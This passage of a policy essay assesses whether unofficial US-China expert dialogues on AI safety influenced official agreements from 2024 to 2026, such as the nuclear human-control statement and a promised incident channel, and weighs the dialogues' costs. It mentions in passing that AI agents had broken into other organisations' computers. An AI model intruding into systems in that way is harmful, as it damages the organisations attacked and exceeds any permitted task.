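Other accounts credit officials with the agreement. According to the aisafetychina newsletter's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, it came out of the Geneva meeting. Kimmel mentions that the two governments launched a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. If officials were already working on the problem together, they might have agreed on one sentence about human control without help from unofficial dialogues.

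Washington also needed no persuading. The Biden administration's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the Pentagon's main statement of nuclear policy, had already committed it to keeping humans in control of nuclear decisions. The experts could therefore have changed only Beijing's view, or Washington's idea of what Beijing would accept. The second is quite plausible. Even if the experts persuaded nobody, the Brookings dialogue would have been useful because the Chinese experts' acceptance of human control gave American officials some reason to expect that Beijing would not refuse.

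The officials who negotiated the statement could say where its wording came from, but they would have the opposite bias to Shanahan's, since few diplomats like to credit professors with their work. Without such an account, we can say only that the experts agreed first and may have made the statement easier to ask for.

The agreement is narrow, too. If an AI system analyses satellite data and reports incoming missiles, the president still decides whether to fire back. This complies with the agreement, even though the decision depends almost entirely on the AI's report. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua CISS wants the two countries to work out detailed ways to assess and control such risks, and to bring in other nuclear powers such as Britain, France and Russia. He considers a complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems unrealistic.

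### Beijing in May 2026

The two governments then held no formal talks on AI risks until 2026. President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May, and the Chinese foreign ministry announced that he and Xi had agreed to set up an official AI dialogue, but did not mention its agenda. Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, named planned talks on "AI protocols" as one of the visit's three most important achievements, according to aisafetychina. He told CNBC the aim was to make sure "nonstate actors don't get a hold of these models", Semafor reported.

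Unofficial talks had already covered AI risks from non-state actors. Tech Policy Press noted before the summit that the Brookings dialogue had led to a report that year on a common understanding of those risks. The match is close, but nothing in Bessent's reported remarks suggests he got the idea from Brookings. The subject is also an easy one for two rival governments to choose, because neither has to admit that its own behaviour is the problem. The spring's news gave them another reason to choose it. An essay from the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a leading Chinese think tank, used Anthropic's Mythos model as an example of how fast the risks were growing.

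Xiao Qian, the deputy director of Tsinghua CISS and Edelman's counterpart in the dialogue, published a more specific list of proposals on 12 May, the day before Trump arrived. She called a sweeping agreement "unrealistic" and suggested four narrow forms of cooperation. By November, official plans included something like three of them:

| Xiao's suggestion, May 2026 | Nearest official plan by November 2026 |
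|---|---|
| Technical exchanges on testing AI for safety | Exchanging best practices for testing advanced models before release |
| Joint or parallel exercises based on imagined AI emergencies | None announced |
| A dialogue on terms and ways of describing risks | Talks on how to classify and grade AI risks |
| A way to communicate about AI incidents | The incident channel |

One would expect this if a good channel had reached the negotiators, but also if the proposals were obvious. Kyle Chan of Brookings wanted official channels and some sharing of incident information, and Cai Cuihong of Fudan University in Shanghai asked for incident reporting and exchanges on testing methods. Godek and Elmgren had proposed a standing official dialogue on incidents. When so many people recommend the same thing in public, nobody can tell whose advice the officials took, or whether they took any. Xiao's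 article could also have reached a reader in the Chinese government without American contacts.

### The September dialogue and incident channel

Bessent expected talks to start within four to eight weeks of the Beijing visit, but they started about four months after it. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI during the eighth round of their trade negotiations, in the United States in September. The Chinese commerce ministry called this their "first dialogue" on AI, although the two governments had already discussed the subject in Geneva. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, led the talks, according to the National Business Daily, a Chinese newspaper.

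The agreements followed at the end of Xi's state visit to Washington. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are short and nearly identical. In both, the governments set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and promise a channel for incidents. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, while the Chinese government said "in" November.

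The most noticeable difference is what each side called the technology. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced both sides had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. The Chinese text still called it AI, despite the experts' earlier work on shared vocabulary.

Neither text defines "incident", which is the more serious gap. Berkowitz found it unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each government would tell the other. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager quoted in The Straits Times, asked whether the word covers a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash. The American glossary has no entry for the word, so the experts had given the officials little to use on this point.

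The choice of negotiators may also have weakened the dialogues' influence. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams consist mainly of people who work on security, but the treasury secretary and a vice-premier who handles trade led the official talks. On 8 October, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the next meeting would be and whether senior officials would attend. Mao Ning, the ministry's spokeswoman, told him to ask the responsible department, according to Wallstreetcn, a Chinese financial news site. A scholar with excellent contacts in the foreign ministry might therefore not have reached the officials responsible for the talks.

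Groups with economic dialogues, such as CSIS and the National Committee, may have been better placed. Bessent chose the National Committee as the audience for a speech on 10 November setting out his aims for the next talks (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). The speech shows that he valued the organisation as an audience, but not that he used anything its dialogues had produced.

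China's foreign ministry left room for unofficial contact. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that China would keep talking to the United States through the official dialogue "and other channels", which he didn't name.

### Shenzhen and an unwritten understanding

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Three days earlier, the US Commerce Department had further restricted China's remote access to advanced chips. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for better coordination against AI's safety risks and for AI to remain under human control. The meeting lasted an hour, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even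 as trade, tech disputes linger*, and also covered trade and Taiwan.

Bessent was more specific the next day. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he says the presidents agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. But his wording changed from "any military decisions" to "major military actions", and later to not launching a "major military operation" without a human involved.

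Those versions would allow different weapons. If a commander sends out 50 drones that choose which trucks to attack, they satisfy the last version because a human launched the operation. They arguably break the first because nobody approves the individual attacks. The Brookings and Tsinghua teams had spent years on such distinctions, but nothing in Bessent's wording suggests that their work reached him.

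No written statement after the meeting included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government had publicly explained how the understanding would work or how anyone would monitor it. Bessent had a reason to make the agreement sound firm, because his administration wanted to present the trip as a success. Xi's published words support the general principle but not a rule about military operations.

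Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios showing how AI errors could start or worsen a war. Unofficial groups seem well suited to writing such scenarios. If Liao was right, these groups had either not written them in seven years of dialogue or not shared them where other specialists could find them.

### Whether the November exchange took place

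The exchange that the two governments promised for November was a round of the new AI dialogue, separate from the leaders' meeting. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, published by Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, quotes a person on the Chinese side as saying that time had been very short, so the two countries would take up specific issues in November. Those included how to grade risks, which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, which incidents each government must report, and how quickly. Yuyuan Tantian had also talked to core participants in Track II dialogues, so at least the people explaining the talks to the Chinese public were listening to those participants.

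The United Daily News, a Taiwanese newspaper, gave 27 November as the date and said officials had held several rounds of preparation on the agenda and participants. A commentary in the Chinese business publication Caixin on 24 November still treated the exchange as upcoming. No public report seems to confirm that it took place or say who attended.

The incident channel, which the governments were still creating in November, doesn't appear to work yet either. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff it or what would happen after an alert. An official could presumably pass on a warning through an embassy, but that was already possible before September.

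### What former negotiators and dialogue participants expect

Before the September summit, Kimmel polled seven former officials and six people working in Track II or AI safety on twelve topics. Some of the topics came from the Oxford Martin list of promising topics, and others from news coverage of the planned talks. The officials had taken part in talks with China under Presidents Obama, Trump and Biden.

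Each person gave every topic two scores from 1 to 5. Feasibility meant the chance that official talks could lead to meaningful progress, given all the ways in which US-China talks fail. Value meant how important the topic was for reducing serious risks from advanced AI. The text of Kimmel's article names five of the twelve topics:

- nuclear risk
- using new AI models to fix holes in open-source software
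- AI that could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or explosives
- biosecurity controls on AI models
- risks from non-state actors

The former officials rated only nuclear risk and open-source software above 50% for feasibility. The other group was more hopeful about nearly every topic and also considered the topics more urgent. When Kimmel combined feasibility and value, the leading topics were all of those above except open-source software.

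The combined ranking can therefore favour topics on which the former officials doubted that talks would succeed. Suppose one topic scores 2.5 for feasibility and 5 for value, while another scores 3.5 for both. The first ranks higher whether one adds the scores (7.5 against 7) or multiplies them (12.5 against 12.25), although talks about the second are more likely to succeed. The ranking is a reasonable way to choose what to attempt, but it isn't a forecast of what the governments will agree on.

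The former officials' caution may come from experience. Kimmel recalls that during Xi's state visit in 2015, the two governments promised not to knowingly support hacking that stole trade secrets to help their companies. The promise applied only to theft with that "intent", and neither side trusted the other to judge intent. It didn't last long. Anyone who saw this happen would have good reason to doubt a similar promise about AI, even if everyone at an unofficial meeting had liked it.

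But former officials can also be too gloomy, because their experience comes from earlier talks and the Chinese position may have changed since. Shanahan told KPBS that, for the first time, he was hearing Chinese participants say that AI was too important not to discuss, even though China was behind in some areas. Samm Sacks, an expert on Chinese technology, said she heard "a sense of shared vulnerability" in the dialogues she attended. People who weren't in those dialogues could easily miss such a change.

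The two groups have also met different people. Experts in unofficial dialogues mostly meet Chinese colleagues who chose to attend and want the conversation to continue, while the former officials negotiated with counterparts who had instructions and might refuse a proposal they privately liked. An official dialogue depends on such counterparts, so the former officials' experience is probably the better guide to what is feasible, but it gives them no special advantage in judging which AI risks matter most.

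With groups this small, one person changing a score by two points moves the average by about 0.3. The best check would be to return to the twelve topics in a year or two and see where the governments had made progress. Announcements shouldn't count for much. In September, the incident channel would have looked like a success for the optimists, but two months later nobody had said who would answer it.

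The gap matters for the insurance argument because hopeful participants may prepare the wrong things. If they overrate the chances of an agreement on biosecurity controls, for example, they could spend years on proposals that officials will never raise. Kimmel suggests that governments should explain what knowledge they lack and come closer to the margins of the dialogues. That would help the experts choose what to prepare, but his advice also implies that officials were not very close to the dialogues in 2026.

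### Prepared channels or willing leaders?

Leaders seem to have controlled the timing of these openings. The military talks resumed after a summit, and the official AI talks did so twice. Kyle Chan told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead over China gave him more freedom to approve AI discussions. Kimmel adds that both governments may have less flattering motives for talking without doing much, such as filling out a summit document, looking responsible, or delaying binding rules. Governments could act on any of these motives without a Track II dialogue.

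Some participants told KPBS that the Trump administration engages with the dialogues less than earlier administrations did. Yet by a rough comparison, the two governments took about as many steps on AI under Trump as under Biden, in half the time. Under Biden, they agreed in November 2023 to discuss AI, met in May 2024 and issued the nuclear statement that November. Under Trump, they agreed in May 2026 to talk, set up the dialogue and promised the incident channel in September, and reached the unwritten understanding in November.

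That doesn't prove the dialogues were useless. AI systems were far more capable by 2026, and AI agents had broken into other organisations' computers, so both governments had stronger reasons to talk. Trump's agreements were also vaguer. The 2024 statement is clear about who decides to use nuclear weapons, while the later understanding doesn't define what counts as a military decision. Closer contact with the experts might have made it more precise, but so might a longer meeting.

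Leaders can also influence the dialogues. Before the September summit, Beran said the National Committee was working out how to use whatever the two presidents said as a starting point for its next meeting. This makes agreement between the two tracks harder to interpret. If experts discuss incident reporting after leaders have announced an incident channel, their interest does not show who had the idea.

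Still, the insurance argument doesn't require experts to create an opening, so Trump and Xi's own reasons for talking don't count against maintaining an unofficial channel. It would count against the channel if their officials did no better than they would have without it.

Officials could probably use the help. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that neither government has an institution that combines the technical ability to evaluate models with national security authority, knowledge of industrial policy and diplomatic coordination. Kimmel says both governments are still working out their positions and recruiting experts. With little time and few specialists, negotiators should welcome definitions and procedures that others have already discussed with the other side.

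But officials' need for help doesn't show that they used it. Beran's account is fairly good evidence that they used the dialogues once, on military contacts. The sequence of events makes it plausible that the dialogues had some influence on the nuclear statement. The Geneva talks went badly despite years of preparation. The official plans of 2026 resemble the experts' proposals, but no negotiator seems to have said that the plans came from those proposals. This record is better evidence that the dialogues had a modest benefit, such as an easier negotiation or a better guess about what Beijing will accept, than that they led to agreements that would otherwise have been impossible.

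The rules for the incident channel could provide better evidence. If the negotiators discuss which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control, they will need a definition, and the American and Chinese glossaries already contain two different ones. If the official rules use either wording or address the difference between them, the experts' work will almost certainly have reached the negotiators. If the officials start from scratch, it will be hard to argue that the dialogues had prepared them for this opening.

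## What the channels cost in money and attention

If unofficial dialogues mostly make official talks a little easier, they are a good investment only if they are cheap. A meeting of a few dozen people costs very little compared with a warship or a large AI model. But the fourth premise of the insurance argument requires a stricter test, which is to compare the dialogues with the best other use of the same money and people's time.

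### What funders have published

The International Dialogues on AI Safety have the fullest public funding record, because several funders list their grants to the Safe AI Forum, which runs the dialogues. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises a few wealthy donors on grants, lists $580,000 for the forum and $500,000 for the dialogues in 2024, both from Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum Operating Expenses* records two grants totalling $1,167,513 for the forum's work on AI policy. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026, each for 12 months. These grants total about $2.7 million.

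Not all of this money paid for meetings. The Safe AI Forum calls the dialogues its flagship event series, but it also employs policy researchers. The total probably also leaves out some costs. The forum began as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and became independent only in 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025), so FAR.AI may have covered some early expenses. The Berggruen Institute helped host the Venice meeting, and two Shanghai institutes helped with the 2025 meeting. These institutes may have paid for rooms and meals.

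Spread over three or four years, $2.7 million comes to between $0.7 million and $0.9 million a year. Tallinn's two 2024 grants alone total nearly $1.1 million, so a reasonable range for this dialogue is $0.7 million to $1.1 million a year.

Dividing the whole $2.7 million by the four meetings that IDAIS describes gives about $670,000 per meeting, which is too high because it counts everything the forum does as a meeting cost. A rough estimate of the direct costs is lower. If 20 of 30 participants take long flights at $4,000 each, the flights cost $80,000. Five hotel nights for everyone at $400 a night add $60,000, and the venue, meals, interpreters and translators might add another $60,000. The total is $200,000, excluding organisers' salaries. Packard's $300,000 grant for 2025, a year with one listed meeting, falls between the two estimates.

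The cost of the other dialogues is harder to estimate. Brookings names the donors behind its dialogue with Tsinghua but doesn't seem to publish the amounts. There also seems to be no separate public figure for Concordia AI's work on dialogues or the Nuclear Threat Initiative's meetings with its Chinese partners. These series may well cost less than IDAIS, since larger institutions run them and they don't publish a statement signed by Turing Award winners after each round.

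The nuclear projects described earlier are only rough comparisons. The Natural Resources Defense Council raised about $1 million for its seismic stations in 1986 (roughly $3 million in today's money), but much of that paid for equipment and fieldwork. The exchange between American and Chinese weapons laboratories used about six full-time American scientists at its peak, so their salaries alone probably cost more than a year of IDAIS.

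### Cheap alone, less cheap together

Nobody seems to publish a reliable total for spending on AI safety and governance, partly because AI companies reveal little about their own spending. Figures for a few organisations give a sense of scale. ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research* shows that METR, a non-profit that tests what advanced AI systems can do, spent $8.2 million in 2024. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and funds other groups, spent $17.4 million that year, according to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. The American government's centre for testing AI models has about $15 million a year, and its British counterpart has almost $90 million.

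Those four add up to about $130 million a year, and $0.9 million for a dialogue is 0.7% of that. The share would be smaller if the comparison included universities, other charities and companies. But Concordia AI counts 12 dialogues between China and the West. If each cost as much as IDAIS, which is probably an overestimate, the total would be nearly $11 million a year, more than METR spent in 2024.

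The money also has other good uses. The grants in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main 2024 round total about $20 million, and the Safe AI Forum's $580,000 is 3% of that. In a separate round that year, the fund recommended about $4.1 million for computer chips with built-in controls, which might one day let countries check how others use them. It also recommended $219,000 for the Oxford China Policy Lab, a research group on China and technology, and by 2026 its recommendations for that group had grown to about $1.4 million.

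A funder could therefore buy more expertise on China without paying for meetings with Chinese experts. Moving a year of IDAIS money to METR would pay for about 40 days of METR's work at its 2024 rate of spending. It isn't obvious which use of the money is best, but all are serious options.

### When a donor leaves

A channel that has to last until an emergency needs donors who will keep paying through quiet years. Nuclear policy groups learned how uncertain such funding is in 2021, when the MacArthur Foundation, then their largest private funder, announced that it would leave the field. Its last grants ran for a few more years. Groups were already planning for the loss of the money when Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, official talks between Washington and Moscow stopped, and unofficial contact became more valuable.

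Foundations often leave a field because they can't see progress, which is reasonable for most kinds of work. But a donor who judges a dialogue by its visible results is likely to drop it before anyone needs it.

Open Philanthropy provided about 43% of the published money for IDAIS, Tallinn 40% and Packard 17%. Neither the forum nor the dialogues appear in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 or 2026 rounds, and Packard halved its grant between those years. The organisers may have found other donors, or may not have asked these ones again. But there are fewer independent donors than the list of foundations suggests, because Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune funds Open Philanthropy, was also a source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's grants in 2026.

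Losing one donor can stop a small dialogue from meeting, even if that donor gave less than half the budget. If salaries and rent take 60% of the budget and the donor gave 40%, the remaining money covers only salaries and rent.

The rules that protect a dialogue's reputation make it even harder to fund. Guest and colleagues advise organisers to seek non-partisan money, so that neither country suspects the meeting serves the other, and the Safe AI Forum takes nothing from corporate AI labs. Both rules seem right, but they exclude governments and companies, which have the most money. A reserve covering a year or two of minimal activity would help, although donors rarely like to give money that will sit in a bank.

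### Four hundred person-days

The IDAIS meeting in Shanghai in July 2025 lasted four days. Thirty-three people, including four who worked for the Safe AI Forum, signed the statement from an earlier meeting in Venice, which suggests the usual size. The table estimates how much time a four-day meeting of 30 senior people might take. Only the length and approximate size come from the record, and the other numbers are guesses.

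| Activity | People | Days each | Person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 30 | 4 | 120 |
| Long-distance travel | 20 | 2 | 40 |
| Reading and preparation | 30 | 2 | 60 |
| Editing the statement and briefing others | 30 | 1 | 30 |
| **Senior participants** | | | **250** |
| Organisers | 3 | 40 | 120 |
| Interpreters and translators | 5 | 6 | 30 |
| **Total** | | | **400** |

Together, the senior participants give up about 250 days, a little more than one person's working year of 220 days. If their time is worth $2,000 a day, that comes to $500,000, more than twice the $200,000 for travel, hotels and the venue. Somebody who flies a long way spends nine days on one meeting, so four meetings a year would take 36 days, about a sixth of a working year.

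These people are also harder to replace than money. Nobody can quickly train a specialist who speaks Chinese, knows which ministry decides what and understands how an AI agent can fail. Governments want the same specialists. Asia Society lists nine American agencies and offices with some part in governing advanced AI, none of which is clearly responsible for testing models or for diplomacy. A June 2026 executive order began setting up a classified process for testing models' cyber capabilities, which will need still more specialists.

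Yoshua Bengio, a founder of IDAIS, also chairs the international scientific report on AI safety. Nine days at a meeting is time he can't spend on that report, though he may learn things there that improve it. Geoffrey Hinton, who has retired from his professorship, presumably gives up less research by attending. The loss could be much greater for a safety researcher at an AI company, who might otherwise have spent the week fixing a fault in a system that millions of people use.

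Some alternatives reach governments more directly. Kimmel notes that Washington invited public comments on its new Board of Trade with China after the May 2026 summit, and he suggests doing the same for the AI talks. Officials could ask, for example, which safety efforts would fail without the other government's involvement. An expert could answer in a day or two and, unlike most participants in an unofficial dialogue, would be sure that the negotiators had asked the question.

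If a dialogue were cancelled, its participants would not spend all the time saved on the best alternative. Eminent scientists receive far more invitations than they can accept, and many would spend the free week at another conference. What participants give up by attending is therefore worth less than the best use of that time. The loss is probably greatest for the younger researchers and China specialists, who have fewer invitations and more unfinished work.

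### What a twelfth dialogue adds

The dialogues share people and donors. Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice foreign minister, led Tsinghua's security centre when its dialogue with Brookings began, and she also signed the IDAIS statements in Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. The Berggruen Institute helps fund the Brookings dialogue. It also helped host IDAIS in Venice, where Berggruen's president signed the statement. If Berggruen changed its priorities, both series could lose support in the same year.

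How much another dialogue adds depends on why the existing ones might fail. Under the invented figures used earlier, a channel has a 50% chance of still working and, if it does, a 20% chance of reaching decision-makers, so it succeeds 10% of the time. If twelve dialogues each had an independent 10% chance of succeeding, the twelfth would raise the chance that at least one succeeds by about three percentage points.

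Now suppose that all twelve dialogues depend on the same ministry, which is willing to listen on 20% of occasions. All twelve fail when the ministry isn't listening, and when it is, at least one of the first eleven has almost certainly survived. The twelfth therefore raises the chance of success by only 0.005 percentage points.

A new dialogue is therefore worth much more if it reaches officials whom existing dialogues don't. Since economic officials led the AI talks of 2026, one economic dialogue with good contacts among them might have added more than several new ones on AI and war. Guest and colleagues also expected a range of complementary dialogues to be valuable, which is a good argument for variety but not for duplicating existing dialogues.

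A spare channel is also worth having if it would survive an event that closes the others. John Lewis's meetings with Chinese weapons experts, for example, continued after the laboratory exchange ended. In years without a crisis, a funder might have called one of those two channels redundant. A useful spare channel for AI might have a different Chinese host, meet in a third country, or take money from a donor who supports none of the others.

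Backup channels are less valuable if the existing ones hardly ever close. CISS, the Tsinghua centre, wrote in 2026 that unofficial dialogues had continued quietly despite growing tensions. CISS runs one of these dialogues, so it is not a neutral source, but the record since 2019 largely supports its claim. Twelve channels that stay open through ordinary tension are more than enough for it, so the case for a thirteenth depends on what might happen in a worse crisis.

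### Costs outside the budget

The channels also carry risks that don't appear in a budget. Besides the damage to participants' standing at home, Guest and colleagues warn that a badly run meeting could leave people more interested in racing to build powerful AI than in making it safe. An employer who fears the leaks that IAPS describes may refuse to let its staff attend. Participants also face legal risks. Under American export controls, telling a foreigner about certain technology can count as an export. The Logan Act of 1799 forbids private citizens to negotiate without permission with foreign governments over disputes with the United States, though prosecutors have hardly ever used it. China's laws on state secrets and espionage are broad, and breaking them can mean prison. Organisers can reduce these risks with careful agendas and legal advice, but the risks will probably be greatest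 in a crisis, when the channel is supposed to be most useful.

### Which number decides

These figures can replace the invented cost of $1 million a year in the break-even rule. One meeting a year might cost $1.4 million, with $0.9 million in grants and $0.5 million for the participants' time. With the earlier invented chances of 5%, 50% and 20%, the benefit must exceed $280 million.

The table changes one number at a time and keeps the others fixed. The low cost leaves out the value of participants' time, and the high cost covers two meetings a year.

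| Number that changes | Range | Benefit needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly cost | $0.7 million to $2.1 million | $140 million to $420 million |
| Chance of an occasion each year | 10% to 1% | $140 million to $1.4 billion |
| Chance that the channel still works | 80% to 5% | $175 million to $2.8 billion |
| Chance that it then reaches decision-makers | 40% to 2% | $140 million to $2.8 billion |

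Cost matters least, even with a generous allowance for time. If the cost estimate is off by a factor of three, so is the answer, but the chance that a working channel reaches decision-makers could be two in five or one in fifty. The chance that the channel still works in an emergency is just as uncertain. That chance is probably high during a diplomatic opening, since the AI dialogues have kept meeting through several bad years, so the answer then depends mainly on whether officials listen and do better because of what they hear.

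Cost matters more when a funder has to choose between projects. In the base case, another project costing $1.4 million a year would beat the dialogue only if it raised the chance of the same benefit by more than ten percentage points when an occasion comes. Better staff for the official incident channel might do that in an emergency, but they would be less likely to do it in an opening on another subject, because they wouldn't have been trained for it.

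The rule also favours cutting a dialogue's cost wherever this does little damage to the two uncertain chances.

### A cheaper channel

A reduced version could bring 12 people together for two days every other year, with a two-hour video call every three months. At the same flight and hotel prices, each meeting would cost about $60,000, or $30,000 a year. A part-time coordinator at $40,000 and another $10,000 for translation and glossary updates would bring the yearly budget to $80,000. Together, the participants would also give up about 38 days a year, worth another $76,000.

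This version costs about a ninth as much as the full one, so if it worked equally well, it would break even at a benefit of about $31 million. It probably wouldn't work as well, because people who meet less often know each other less well. If meeting less often halved the chance that the channel still works when needed, the full version's extra meetings would be worth their cost only if the benefit exceeded about $500 million.

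Nobody knows whether fewer meetings would halve that chance or barely change it. Funders who support several dialogues could find out by moving one or two to the reduced schedule and occasionally sending all the groups the same test question. If experts in the reduced groups still replied within a day and could still get an answer from an official, the other groups could cut back too.

Organisers can also save time by meeting where people are already going. The first IDAIS meeting took place just before the British government's AI Safety Summit, when many people in the field were travelling to England anyway. Attaching a two-day meeting to a conference could save most of the travel and some of the hotel bills. But a crowded week leaves less time for people to get to know each other over dinners and long walks, so this arrangement suits an established group better than a new one.

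Each core participant should name a successor, preferably someone at least 15 years younger, and bring that person to every second meeting. This requires one extra seat and protects the channel against retirements, which are much easier to predict than political crises. The successor should have a real task, such as keeping the glossary up to date, because someone who attends only as a professor's assistant won't earn much trust.

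A contact list costs almost nothing. It needs to record how to reach each person at night, what they understand, which officials they can reach and when they last replied. A coordinator can check it twice a year, taking an afternoon each time. But a leaked list of Chinese experts willing to take calls from Americans could get those experts into trouble, so the coordinator should keep as few copies as possible and record only what each person has agreed to.

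A yearly review of the glossaries would be more useful than another conference. The most urgent addition is "incident", which the American glossary still lacks, and both sides could draft an entry by email. If the official talks settle on a definition first, the experts should adopt it and spend the time on something else.

Finally, organisers and donors should agree in advance when a dialogue should end. They should stop if, over two years, no official in one of the capitals asks for or accepts a briefing, or if fewer than half of the core participants answer a test question within two days. Both would be better tests than policy change. They should also stop, or merge with another series, if a different dialogue reaches the same officials through mostly the same people. Someone other than the organisers should decide, since the organisers' jobs may depend on the outcome.

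As in the shipping model, a single bad year shouldn't end a series. If a dialogue does close, the organisers can preserve some of its work by publishing the glossary, introducing the younger participants to another group and, with everyone's permission, handing over the contact list.
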